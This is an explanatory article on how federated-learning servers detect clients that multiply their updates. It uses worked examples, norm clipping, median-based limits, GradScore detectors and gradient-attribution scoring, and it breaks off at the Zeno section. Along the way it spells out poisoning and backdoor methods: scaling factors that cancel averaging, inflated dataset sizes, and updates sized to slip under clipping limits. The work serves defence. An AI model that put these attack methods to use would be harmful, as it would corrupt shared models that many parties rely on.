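# Detecting clients that amplify their gradients in federated learning

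## How one amplified update changes the shared model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties, called clients, hold and do not share. Clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting change to a central server, which averages the changes into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and gave it its standard averaging algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is ideal training material for a keyboard or photo app, and much of it is private. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives the example of medical records, which may cover many patients in total but sit in separate health systems that cannot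 easily pool them.

Because the data stays with the clients, the server cannot see how a client arrived at its update. A client can therefore send something other than what its training produced. A simple way to do this is to multiply the update by a number, called the amplification factor, before sending it. A client that uses a factor above 1 gains more than its share of influence over the average. In detection, the server tries to identify that client from the updates it receives and any data it holds itself.

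### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them so as to lower a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. In federated learning this happens in rounds. Under federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current global model.
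2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
3. Each client subtracts the global model it received from the model it now has, and sends the difference to the server. This difference is the client update.
4. The server takes the weighted mean of the client updates and adds it to the global model, which is then ready for the next round.

The weights follow the amount of data. If client 1 has n₁ training examples, client 2 has n₂, and all the participating clients have n between them, then

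new global model = old global model + (n₁/n) × update₁ + (n₂/n) × update₂ + …

A client with 200 examples therefore counts for twice as much as a client with 100. In the original algorithm, clients send whole models instead of differences, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) defines the update as above, as the local model minus the global model. Other papers reverse the sign and have the server subtract the update.

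Many papers use the term "amplified gradients" instead of "amplified updates". The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps go the opposite way. If a client takes a single step on all its data, its update is minus the gradient times a step size, so multiplying the gradient by a factor multiplies the update by the same factor. If it takes several steps, the update is the sum of those steps, each taken against a gradient computed at a slightly different point. Amplification works the same way whether the client takes one step or several.

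A data-protection briefing from the European Union (2025) separates cross-device systems, whose clients are large numbers of phones or wearables that each hold one person's data, from cross-silo systems, whose clients are a handful of organisations, such as banks or hospitals, that each hold a lot. In either kind, the clients' datasets rarely look like random draws from one common pool, since one person's messages, for example, do not represent everyone's. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed". It is the main complication for any detector because honest clients with different data send different updates, so an unusual update may come from an honest client.

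### An example with ten clients

In this example, the shared model has two parameters, currently at (0, 0). The server holds a small validation dataset, and the model's loss on it is half the squared distance from the parameters to the point (1, 0). The loss is therefore 0.5 at the start and zero at (1, 0). Ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in the round, so the server gives each update a weight of one tenth.

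Nine of the clients are honest. Three send the update (0.5, 0.1), three send (0.5, 0) and three send (0.5, −0.1). Their updates are the same in the first parameter and differ slightly in the second, as they would for clients with non-IID data. The tenth client's training produces (0.1, 0.4). Nobody could tell from these two numbers whether the tenth client is malicious or has unusual data.

Norm and cosine similarity are two ways to compare such updates. The norm of an update is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The honest updates have norms of 0.50 or 0.51, and the tenth client's update has a norm of 0.41, so at this stage it is the shortest of the ten. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two updates. It is their inner product divided by the product of their norms, and it ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.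 Between any two honest updates it is at least 0.92. Between the tenth client's update and (0.5, 0) it is 0.24, so these two are not far from perpendicular. The same formulas apply to real models, which have millions or billions of parameters.

If the tenth client sends its update without amplifying it, the mean of all ten updates is (0.46, 0.04), and adding that mean to the model lowers the loss to 0.147.

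### How multiplication cancels the average

If the tenth client multiplies its update by ten, it sends (1, 4). The server still divides every update by ten, which cancels the multiplication, so the client adds its full update of (0.1, 0.4) to the model instead of (0.01, 0.04). The nine honest clients still contribute (0.45, 0) in total.

| What the tenth client sends | Norm of that update | Mean update | Loss after the round |
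|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the server averages the other nine) | – | (0.5, 0) | 0.125 |
| (0.1, 0.4) | 0.41 | (0.46, 0.04) | 0.147 |
| (1, 4), amplified ten times | 4.12 | (0.55, 0.4) | 0.181 |

The honest clients' updates to the second parameter average out to zero, so the tenth client alone has set it to 0.4. Yet the loss fell from 0.5 to 0.181. If the server tracked only the global model's loss from round to round, this round would look fairly good.

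Averaging does not prevent the client from using a larger factor. A factor of 100 would put the model at (1.45, 4), with a loss of 8.1. In general, a client's contribution to the change in the model is its update times its weight times the factor it chose. The factor that exactly cancels the averaging is one divided by the weight, which is ten for ten equally weighted clients.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), one of two 2018 papers that made this arithmetic well known, calls the technique model replacement. In the paper, the server multiplies the sum of the updates by η/n, where n is the total number of clients, including those not taking part in the round, and η is a step size the server chooses. The attacker cancels this scaling by multiplying its update by n/η. The image-classification experiments had 100 clients, with ten taking part in each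 round, and η was 1, so each update counted for one hundredth and the factor was 100. When η equals the total number of clients divided by the number taking part, the rule becomes the ordinary mean, and the factor is again the number of updates averaged. The technique is called replacement because, late in training, the honest updates roughly cancel one another and leave a model close to the attacker's own. In the ten-client example, the honest updates all point the same way and don't cancel, so the model ends at (0.55, 0.4) rather than at the tenth client's (0.1, 0.4).

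Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) called the same technique boosting in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. They defined the factor as one over the client's weight, so with their ten clients the factor was ten.

The weakness of the mean was known before either paper. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) studied servers that collect gradients from many machines, some of them Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything, through fault or malice. They proved that if the server combines the vectors in a fixed weighted sum with no zero weights, a single Byzantine client can make the result any vector it chooses. The client subtracts what the others will contribute from the result it wants, then divides by its own weight. The tenth client in the example would send (−3.5, 4) to place the model at exactly (0.1, 0.4).

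That construction requires the client to know what every other client is sending. Theorists usually assume it does. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) assumes attackers who know the whole system, can collude, and may report a false loss along with a false gradient. Amplification requires only the client's own update and a rough estimate of its weight, and a wrong estimate only makes the effect somewhat stronger or weaker.

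A client can also raise its influence without changing its update. FedAvg weights clients by the size of their datasets. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that clients report those sizes themselves and the server has no effective way to check them. Suppose each of the ten clients has 100 examples, but the tenth declares 900. Its weight rises from one tenth to one half, the mean becomes (0.3, 0.2), and the loss after the round is 0.265. This is worse than amplifying the update ten times, because the false claim also shrinks the weight of every honest client. The update still has a norm of 0.41, so a server that measures only updates would find nothing wrong. The server has to account for the client's weight when it checks the size of an update, or ignore declared dataset sizes.

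### What a client gains by amplifying

Clients amplify their gradients mainly to damage the model, plant a backdoor in it, or collect credit they have not earned. The server needs to distinguish these cases because they leave different traces.

A client trying to damage the model will usually reverse its update as well as enlarge it. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), a study of models that predict engine failure, the attacking client computes an honest update and multiplies it by −10 or −2. If the tenth client in the example did this to an honest update of (0.5, 0), a factor of −10 would move the model to (−0.05, 0) and raise the loss to 0.551, above its starting value. A factor of −2 would move the model to (0.35, 0) with a loss of 0.211, so training would continue, but more slowly. When the server takes a plain mean, one client with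 a large enough factor can do as much damage as many clients, although the US standards agency, NIST (2025), says in its catalogue of attacks that degrading a federated model's accuracy usually takes a large percentage of the clients.

A client can also do damage without intending any harm. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) considers clients who care only about how well the final model works on their own data. When the datasets differ, the average model suits no client perfectly, and a client far from the average can gain by amplifying its gradients. In the paper's four-client example, the model has one parameter, and honest training settles at 1.25. If client 1 triples its gradients, training settles at about 0.94. Client 1's own loss drops from 1.56 to 0.88, while client 3's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. The other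 two clients benefit slightly, but the average loss over all four rises from 2.47 to 2.62. In a related example, the clients estimate averages and each chooses its own amplification factor. When there are many clients, they amplify on average, and everyone's error grows. An amplified update is therefore not proof of sabotage, which matters for how a server treats a client it has caught.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer on certain inputs while it works normally on everything else. One backdoor tested by Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds. Amplification stops the averaging from diluting the backdoor. Without it, averaging the attacker's update with those of nine honest clients cuts the backdoor to a tenth of its strength, and with ninety-nine, to a hundredth. A backdoor this weak soon fades, because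 the honest clients are training the model to label green cars as cars. At full strength, it can become established in a single round. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changes, so the server's validation loss is a poor guide to whether the model has a backdoor, unless the validation data include green cars.

The third reason is money, or another reward the server gives for good work. *ACE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes banks that train a model together and share the profit according to how much each contributed. A bank that inflates its measured contribution takes profit from the others. It also wants the model to stay accurate, since it will use the model too. The final models did stay accurate in the paper's experiments, so a server that waits for visible damage would never notice the inflation.

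Some servers score a client by the cosine similarity between its update and the mean. Amplification can raise this score because it pulls the mean towards the client's update. In the example, the tenth client scores 0.33 when it sends its plain update and 0.77 when it sends the amplified one, although both updates point in the same direction. It then ranks above the three honest clients that sent (0.5, −0.1), whose score falls to 0.68.

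Systems that reward strangers for updates already exist. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) presents Gauntlet, an incentive scheme on the Bittensor blockchain that let anyone help train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using Gauntlet for a model with 72 billion parameters. In the latter system, a validator scores the submitted updates and selects which participants' updates enter each round's average. The system also rescales updates relative to the median norm, so that nobody can dominate the average just by sending a very large one.

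### Why size gives amplification away, and why the server needs a name

Amplification is the easiest update manipulation to detect. Multiplying an update by ten multiplies its norm by ten, and the server can compute a norm without validation data or records of earlier rounds. In the example, the tenth client's norm rises from 0.41 to 4.12 while the other nine stay at about 0.5. Other manipulations do not change the norm in this way. The aircraft-engine study also tests a client that flips its failure labels before training and then trains as instructed, and the norm of its update looks normal. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) calls ignoring updates above some norm a reasonable defence, since boosted attacks are likely to produce updates with large norms. Bhagoji and colleagues found that both a check of validation accuracy and a statistical comparison of the updates could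 expose their plain boosted update.

A smaller amplification factor gives a client less influence over the shared model but is harder to detect. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* calls a factor of −10 "loud", and treats −2 as close enough to the honest range that a naive norm check will miss it. The tenth client's update is small enough that the client could multiply it by 1.2 and it would still be no longer than its neighbours', but this would give the client only a fifth more influence.

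Bagdasaryan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They grant that scaled-up models "may seem easy to detect", but argue that federated learning is meant to learn from unusual clients, so the server ought to accept models that differ a lot from the current one. This is a fair objection to rejecting every update that looks unusual, but it is weaker against rejecting an update with a norm of 4.12 when the others have norms of 0.5. The server still has to measure how much honest clients' norms vary in a real system.

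A server can protect the current round without deciding which client is amplifying. Clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit, removes most of the gain from amplification, and robust aggregation rules replace the mean with a statistic that a minority of clients cannot move as far. But completely undoing the tenth client's amplification only lowers the loss from 0.181 to 0.147, while leaving the client out lowers it to 0.125. Blanchard and colleagues note that a server could cancel a Byzantine client's effect by setting its weight to zero, but that this "requires means to detect which worker is Byzantine". If the server excludes an honest client by mistake, the model loses that client's data, which may be data no other client has.

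Repairing the model also requires identifying the client that sent the amplified update, because every later round has built on that update. Jia and colleagues cite FedRecover, which can rebuild a clean global model without retraining from scratch once the server knows which clients were malicious. Their own method looks for those clients after the model is deployed and someone has noticed a wrong answer. Both methods depend on records of each client's updates, which the original design of federated learning discouraged keeping. McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates can and should be short-lived, and that clients could send them through an anonymising network, because averaging does not require knowing where an update came from. A server can still clip anonymous updates, but it cannot trace one back to a client, and without stored updates it cannot work out later how each client changed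 the model.

A server that pays clients has to score each client's contribution, whether or not any client is suspected of amplifying its gradients. Clipping the tenth client's update protects the model but doesn't determine how much that client should be paid.

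## Checking and limiting the size of updates

To check for amplified updates, a server measures each update's length, works out what length is normal for the round, and flags or shortens any updates that are much longer.

### Measuring, flagging and clipping

One common way to do this has five steps:

1. Compute the norm of each client's update over all the model's parameters, and again over the parameters of each layer.
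2. Take the median of the round's norms.
3. Subtract the median from each norm, ignore the signs, and take the median of the results. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far a typical norm lies from the median.
4. Set a limit, for example the median plus three times 1.48 × MAD. The factor 1.48 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the norms follow a bell curve.
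5. Flag every update whose norm exceeds the limit, or clip it by multiplying it by the limit divided by its norm.

In the ten-client example, the median norm is 0.510 and the tenth client's amplified update has a norm of 4.12. Six of the ten norms equal 0.510, so the MAD is zero and the limit equals the median. A server therefore needs a minimum allowance above the median, such as a tenth of the median, to avoid flagging updates that are barely longer. Real norms vary more. If the nine honest norms were 0.42, 0.45, 0.47, 0.49, 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.57 and 0.61, the median would still be 0.51, the MAD would be 0.05 and the limit would be 0.73. The tenth client, whose unamplified update has a norm of 0.41, could multiply it by 1.7 and stay under that limit.

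A threshold based on the mean and standard deviation of the update norms would work badly because one huge norm inflates both. In a round of ten clients, no norm can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, however large it is, so a server that flagged only norms beyond that point would never catch an amplifying client.

If the server clips the tenth client's update to the median norm, (1, 4) becomes (0.12, 0.49), and the loss after the round is 0.146 instead of 0.181. The clipped update is still about a quarter longer than (0.1, 0.4), the update that the client's training produced, because the limit comes from the other clients' norms.

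The layer norms matter because large layers dominate the overall norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared layer norms. Suppose a client's update has a norm of 1 in the large layers and 0.1 in the small final layer. If the client multiplies only the final layer's update by five, that layer's norm rises to 0.5, but the overall norm rises only from 1.00 to 1.12. A server that checks every layer would detect this, although each extra check adds another chance of flagging an honest client.

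### Fixed, relative and learned limits

A server can set a fixed limit before training. Colluding clients cannot move it, but the right value is hard to guess. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, recorded the norms of honest updates on six standard federated learning tasks. They had to cover a range of 0.22 to 135 across the tasks, and 0.25 to 3.6 over the course of training on a single task, predicting text from Shakespeare. A limit of 3.6 would let a client whose normal update has a norm of 0.25 amplify it by a factor of 14.

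A limit relative to the current round adjusts to such changes automatically. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the median norm of the round's updates as a bound, then clips the updates it accepts to a second, smaller bound. Any median depends on an honest majority. If four of ten clients amplify their updates, the median still lies among the honest norms, but if five do, all sending updates of norm 4.12, it jumps to about 2.3. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, warn that because servers pick clients at random, a defence has to withstand more malicious clients in a round than their overall number would suggest.

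The server can also learn the limit from past rounds. In *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (2026), the median norm of one round becomes the clipping limit for the next. Andrew and colleagues use a more gradual rule:

new limit = old limit × exp(−0.2 × (b − q))

Here b is the share of clients whose norm was at or below the old limit, and q is the server's target share, which is 0.5 for the median. The limit rises when too many updates exceed it and falls when too few do. Starting from 0.1, the limit would pass the honest norms in the ten-client example after 17 rounds. The rule uses only whether each norm exceeded the limit, so one client in ten can shift the limit by only about 2% per round, whether its norm is 0.6 or 600.

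Clients may know a limit learned in this way before they train, so an attacker can make its update exactly as long as the limit allows. The system of Andrew and colleagues is meant to protect the privacy of honest clients, so it has clients clip their own updates. An amplifying client would skip that step, so for protection the server has to measure and clip the updates itself. *Adap DP-FL* (2022), another privacy method, bases each client's limit on that client's own gradients in the previous round. If a server used this approach for detection, a client could raise its limit by sending slightly longer updates each round.

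Clipping to the median shortens up to half the updates in every round, but Andrew and colleagues found that on five of their six tasks it did about as well as the best fixed limit chosen in hindsight. On the remaining task, built from Stack Overflow posts, it scored 51.5, compared with 56.1 for the best fixed limit. These experiments had no attackers, so they measure clipping's effect on normal training but not the protection it gives.

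### Why honest updates differ in size

Most of the variation in the norms of honest clients' updates comes from how the clients train. A higher learning rate (the size of each step) or more steps usually makes an update longer. Clients with more data usually take more steps. A client that goes through 100 images five times in batches of 20 takes 25 steps, while one with 200 images takes 50.

The norm grows more slowly than the number of steps, however, because the steps get smaller as a client approaches the model that best fits its own data. Suppose a client has one parameter that starts at a distance of 1 from its best value, with a loss of half the squared distance and a learning rate of 0.1. It moves 0.41 in 5 steps and 0.995 in 50, so ten times as many steps make the update only 2.4 times as long. If the server divided each norm by the number of steps, the result for 50 steps would be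 about a quarter of the result for 5.

Unusual data also produces long updates because the global model fits it poorly. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) compared updates on image tasks and found that their sizes varied more when the clients' data were non-IID. They also varied more for AlexNet than for ResNet-18, a later image classifier. Norms change from round to round as training proceeds, and Andrew and colleagues note that the pattern is hard to predict without knowing the system. Training can become unstable even without an attacker, and *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) used a learned clipping limit to stop honest updates from growing too large.

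Clipping long honest updates can therefore stop the model from learning from those clients' data. *EPISODE* (2023) gives an example with two clients and one parameter, which starts at 0. With one choice of numbers, the clients' updates are +3 and −4, and the best value for the two together is −0.5. The mean of the updates is also −0.5, so FedAvg reaches the best value in one round. If the server clips both updates to a length of 2, they become +2 and −2 and cancel out, so the model stays at 0 in every round.

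To make norms comparable, the server should:

- have all clients in a round start from the same global model, and subtract that model from what they return;
- prescribe the learning rate, the training method and preferably the number of steps, instead of correcting for numbers that clients report and could falsify;
- undo any compression, and leave out stored values that training does not adjust by gradient steps, such as the running averages some layers keep;
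- multiply each norm by the client's weight in the average.

The last of these detects the client that declared 900 examples instead of 100, because its weighted norm is 0.21, while an honest client's is about 0.03. Weighting all clients equally, as Andrew and colleagues did, removes the problem. A malicious client can ignore a prescribed learning rate, but if it trains with a higher one, it sends a longer update, and the norm check applies to it as to any other amplified update.

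### The evidence for norm clipping

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* reported encouraging early results for clipping, which it tested on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. It took part in every round, knew the limit, and kept its update within it, so the server would accept that update unchanged whether it clipped longer updates or ignored them. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 did not stop it, though adding a little random noise to the model as well helped.

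The limit worked because the attacker had to multiply its update by 30 to cancel the averaging. To have a norm of 3 after amplification, the update had to start with a norm of 0.1, and such a small update could do little to train the backdoor. The test also favoured the defence, because honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s and so train the backdoor away. The paper suggested that an attacker might do better by directly designing the most harmful update within the limit, or by spreading the attack over many rounds.

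Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran later, harder tests in *SoK*, with 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and several attackers in every round. They distinguish model poisoning, in which clients tamper with their updates, for example by reversing them or replacing them with noise, from data poisoning, in which clients train on altered data. Most of the data-poisoning attacks are backdoors, and some of these also amplify the update. The table gives their averages for the plain mean, norm clipping and FLAME, which removes updates pointing in unusual directions, clips the rest to the median norm and adds noise.

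| Average result (%) | Plain mean | Norm clipping | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | 62.4 | 77.9 | 76.6 |
| Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 65.4 | 67.4 |
| Attack success under data poisoning, MNIST | 76.7 | 75.6 | 22.2 |
| Attack success under data poisoning, CIFAR-10 | 57.9 | 54.5 | 17.9 |

Clipping alone clearly helped against tampered updates but did almost nothing against poisoned data. FLAME did much better in the last two rows, probably mainly because it checks the direction of updates, although noise may have contributed.

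In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a single client could plant a backdoor by scaling its update to exactly the length the server allows. This worked under any limit loose enough for the model to learn properly. The type of backdoor probably explains part of the difference from the 2019 result, since honest clients are unlikely to have correctly labelled images containing an artificial trigger. Fenaux and colleagues argue that size limits stop large deviations but let small ones through, and they combine such defences with a short retraining of the global model on clean data, which removes weak backdoors.

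Even so, *FedGraM* (2025) describes size limits as widely used in practice and easy to combine with cryptographic tools, which matters when the server cannot see individual updates and needs proof that each norm is within the limit. Recent systems usually combine them with other defences. Some designs, such as centred clipping, limit an update's distance from the previous round's aggregate instead of its distance from zero.

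### GradScore, DeMAC and FLSec

Some detectors measure the norm of a gradient instead of the norm of the update. *DeMAC* (Yang, Gu and He) defines a client's GradScore as the norm of the loss gradient in the final layer of its local model, computed on the client's training data after the model's first pass through that data. The idea is that late in training the global model already fits honest data well, so the gradients on it are small. Poisoned examples contradict what the model has learned, so they produce large gradients. In a test on MNIST, the score rose with the share of poisoned images in each batch.

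The resulting detector, DeMAC, starts once the global model's accuracy on a validation dataset has settled. In each round after that, it ranks the clients by GradScore and removes the highest-scoring ones. The server is assumed to know how many clients are malicious. *Towards defending adaptive backdoor attacks in Federated Learning*, by the same researchers, presents FLSec, which uses the same score and also removes a set share of the clients, but has no automatic test for when to start.

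Both systems did well against amplified backdoor updates in most settings. In FLSec's test on MNIST, the backdoor worked on 99.8% of the triggered images without a defence and on 0.4% with FLSec, while ordinary accuracy rose from 39.5% to 97.3%. On a dataset of loan records, the backdoor's success fell from 98.1% to zero, but ordinary accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 76.2% without an attack.

In the DeMAC experiments, the attacker amplified its update 30 times, and the data were spread over 100 clients with varying unevenness. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate was between 3% and 8% for moderately uneven data but 99.98% for the most uneven. When the attack came 200 rounds later, the success rate on the most uneven data fell to 2.4%. On MNIST, slightly relaxing the test for settled accuracy made DeMAC start earlier and cut the success rate from 99.8% to 1.3%. DeMAC's score could identify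 the attacker in these cases, but the original attacks came before DeMAC had started. An attacker can exploit this delay by striking early or while accuracy is still fluctuating.

Despite these results, GradScore is not a test for amplification. Yang and colleagues state as a theorem that scaling an update leaves the score unchanged, and their proof computes the gradient at the unscaled model in both cases. A client that trains honestly and then multiplies its update by ten therefore has an ordinary GradScore. The score instead detects poisoned training data, which makes it useful against a backdoor client that keeps its update small. In tests without amplification, DeMAC suppressed a repeated backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 that began after 80 rounds, while the four robust aggregation rules it was compared with did not. It failed on MNIST when four of the ten clients in each round were malicious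 and the attack began after only ten rounds.

The server also does not have the clients' training data, so it would have to trust a score that the client reports, and a malicious client could report a low one. If the server instead estimated the gradient from the update, amplification would change the score after all. A plain norm check would probably have been enough for updates amplified 30 times, and it needs only the update from the client.

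### What an update of ordinary size can do

A size limit caps how far one client can move the model in one round. The cap is the limit times the client's weight, or 0.051 in the ten-client example if the server clips to the median. Because the cap applies per client, an attacker who controls several clients can divide a large update among them. A client can also push in the same direction for a hundred rounds and move the model up to a hundred times as far, unless the honest clients push it back.

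A client can stay within the size limit and still send an update in any direction. Suppose the tenth client sends (−0.51, 0), which points directly away from the best model. Its norm is 0.51, the same as the honest update's (0.5, 0.1), so the server neither flags nor clips it. The loss after the round is 0.181, the same as when the client amplified its original update ten times and the server did not check or clip it. The server can't distinguish these two updates of equal norm without information about which direction lowers the loss.

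## Scoring each update against a validation gradient

A server with a small labelled dataset can find out which direction lowers the loss. At the start of each round, it computes the validation gradient, which is the gradient of the global model's loss on that dataset. The server then compares every client's update with this gradient. It computes the gradient only once per round, and each comparison takes one inner product.

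### Deriving the score

Let L be the validation loss, w the global model, g the validation gradient at w, and u a client's update. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. For the loss after the server adds u to the model, it gives

L(w + u) = L(w) + ⟨g, u⟩ + ½ uᵀHu + …

Here ⟨g, u⟩ is the inner product of the gradient and the update. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes as the parameters move. If the update is short, the term with H is much smaller than the one before it, because it shrinks with the square of the update's length. Dropping it and everything after it leaves

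fall in loss ≈ −⟨g, u⟩

The right-hand side is the gradient attribution score. A small step in the client's direction would lower the validation loss if the score is positive and raise it if the score is negative.

In the ten-client example, the gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, 0), so an update's score is its first entry. Each honest client's update scores 0.5, and the tenth client's unamplified update scores 0.1. The reversed update (−0.51, 0), which passed the norm check, scores −0.51. The server can estimate how much the whole round lowers the loss by adding up the scores, each multiplied by the client's weight. With no amplification, the estimate is 0.46, while the loss falls by 0.353. The difference comes from the curvature, which the score leaves out.

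The same reasoning underlies TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced for tracing a model's behaviour back to single training examples. When a model trains on one example at a time, each step is minus the learning rate times the gradient on that example. Putting this step into the formula above gives

fall in test loss ≈ learning rate × ⟨gradient on the test example, gradient on the training example⟩

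TracIn adds up these terms over every step that used the training example. Examples with a positive total are "proponents" of the model's answer, and those with a negative total are "opponents". If the server used the true change in loss at each step instead of the first-order estimate, the totals for all the training examples would add up exactly to the fall in test loss over training. When a step uses a batch of examples, TracIn divides the estimate among them according to each example's gradient.

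Replaying every step takes a lot of computation, so the practical version computes gradients only at saved copies of the model (checkpoints). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. The first-order approximation itself worked well in a test on handwritten digits, where the estimated and actual changes in loss per step had a correlation of 0.978. But Garima and colleagues assume that training steps are small, and an amplifying client deliberately violates that assumption.

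### From a training example to a client

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) extends TracIn to a whole dataset by summing the terms for all the examples. A federated server cannot do this because it never receives the gradients on a client's examples. It receives only the update, which is the sum of the client's local steps.

*Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the training gradient with the client's update. A client's total is the sum of its gradient attribution scores over the rounds in which it took part. The derivation treats each update as a single gradient step from the global model, but in the experiments each client went through its data five times in batches of 16, so a client with 500 images took 160 steps.

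The Taylor expansion holds for any u, however the client produced it, so the score is still a valid estimate of the update's effect as long as the update is short. The score is less reliable as a measure of the client's data, because most of the local steps started from models that the server never received.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly estimates of this kind deteriorate in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. They removed single examples from single training steps, retrained, and compared the real effect on the final loss with the predicted one. For a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and only 0.09 at 0.001. The errors also grew with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training, but a server that scores one round at a time avoids that accumulation.

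Deng and colleagues found that the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, is a second source of error. Formulas derived for plain gradient descent did poorly on models trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. On the language model GPT-2, correcting for AdamW raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.73. Federated servers mostly avoid this error because each client's update already includes the effect of the client's optimiser, but it returns if the server applies its own optimiser to the averaged update. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts attribution scores to Adam, a close relative of AdamW.

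### What amplification does to the score

If a client multiplies its update by c, its score grows by the same factor. The tenth client's score rises from 0.1 to 1.0, twice that of any honest client. Yet if the server applied the amplified update alone, the model would move to (1, 4) and the loss would rise from 0.5 to 8.

| Update | Score | Loss if the server applied it alone |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0), honest | 0.5 | 0.125 |
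| (0.5, 0.1) or (0.5, −0.1), honest | 0.5 | 0.130 |
| (0.1, 0.4), tenth client, not amplified | 0.1 | 0.485 |
| (1, 4), tenth client, amplified ten times | 1.0 | 8.000 |
| (−0.51, 0), reversed | −0.51 | 1.140 |

If a server divided a reward in proportion to these scores, the tenth client would get 2% of it without amplification and 18% with it. Amplification never changes the sign of a score, so it helps only clients whose scores are already positive. An attacker who multiplies an honest update of (0.5, 0) by −10 gets a score of −5 and is easy to detect. Amplification benefits a client that wants undeserved credit, or one whose backdoor update also slightly improves the model on ordinary inputs.

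TracIn has a similar weakness with ordinary data. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* notes that some outlying examples have very large gradients, so TracIn overestimates their influence. A client that amplifies its gradients becomes an outlier of this kind.

### Adding the second-order term

The error comes from the curvature term, which the score ignores. If s is the score of the unamplified update, then to second order

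fall in loss from c × u alone ≈ c × s − ½ c² × uᵀHu

The benefit grows in proportion to c and the damage in proportion to c². When s and uᵀHu are both positive, the amplified update raises the loss once c exceeds 2s / uᵀHu. In the example, H is the identity matrix, so uᵀHu is the squared norm of the update. The tenth client's update has a squared norm of 0.17, so its limit is 2 × 0.1 / 0.17, or about 1.18. For an honest update of (0.5, 0), the limit is 4. At c = 10, the tenth client's update has a first-order benefit of 1.0 and second-order damage of 8.5, which accounts for the rise of 7.5 in the loss.

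Applying an update alone is a harsh test, because the server never does this. In the actual round, it averages all ten updates and the loss falls to 0.181. To divide up that fall, the server can calculate the second-order term for the mean update and split each interaction between two clients evenly between them. If p is the client's weight and ū is the mean update, the client's corrected contribution is

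p × (s − ½ uᵀHū)

where s and u now belong to the update the client actually sent. Each honest client contributes between 0.034 and 0.038, and the amplifying client contributes −0.0075. The ten contributions add up to 0.319, the exact fall in loss. Had the tenth client not amplified its update, its contribution would have been 0.007, so amplification turned a small benefit into a small cost.

The correction adds little computation. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which scores single training examples, needs one extra backward pass per training step for its second-order version and none for its first-order version. A federated server needs to calculate Hū only once per round because all the clients share it. Alternatively, the server could compute the validation gradient before and after the round and score every update against the average of the two. When the loss is quadratic,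 as in the example, this gives the same scores without a Hessian.

A corrected contribution of −0.0075 is still much weaker evidence of amplification than a norm of 4.12 when the other clients' norms are 0.5. The correction mainly prevents the client from receiving credit. In a real network, a heavily amplified update may also move the model so far that two terms of the expansion no longer approximate the loss well.

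### Zeno and Zeno++

Detectors that predate these methods deal with long updates by subtracting a penalty for size. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, score an update by how much it lowers the loss on a few of the server's examples, minus a multiple of its squared norm. Written for client updates, the formula is

Zeno score = L(w) − L(w + u) − λ × ‖u‖²

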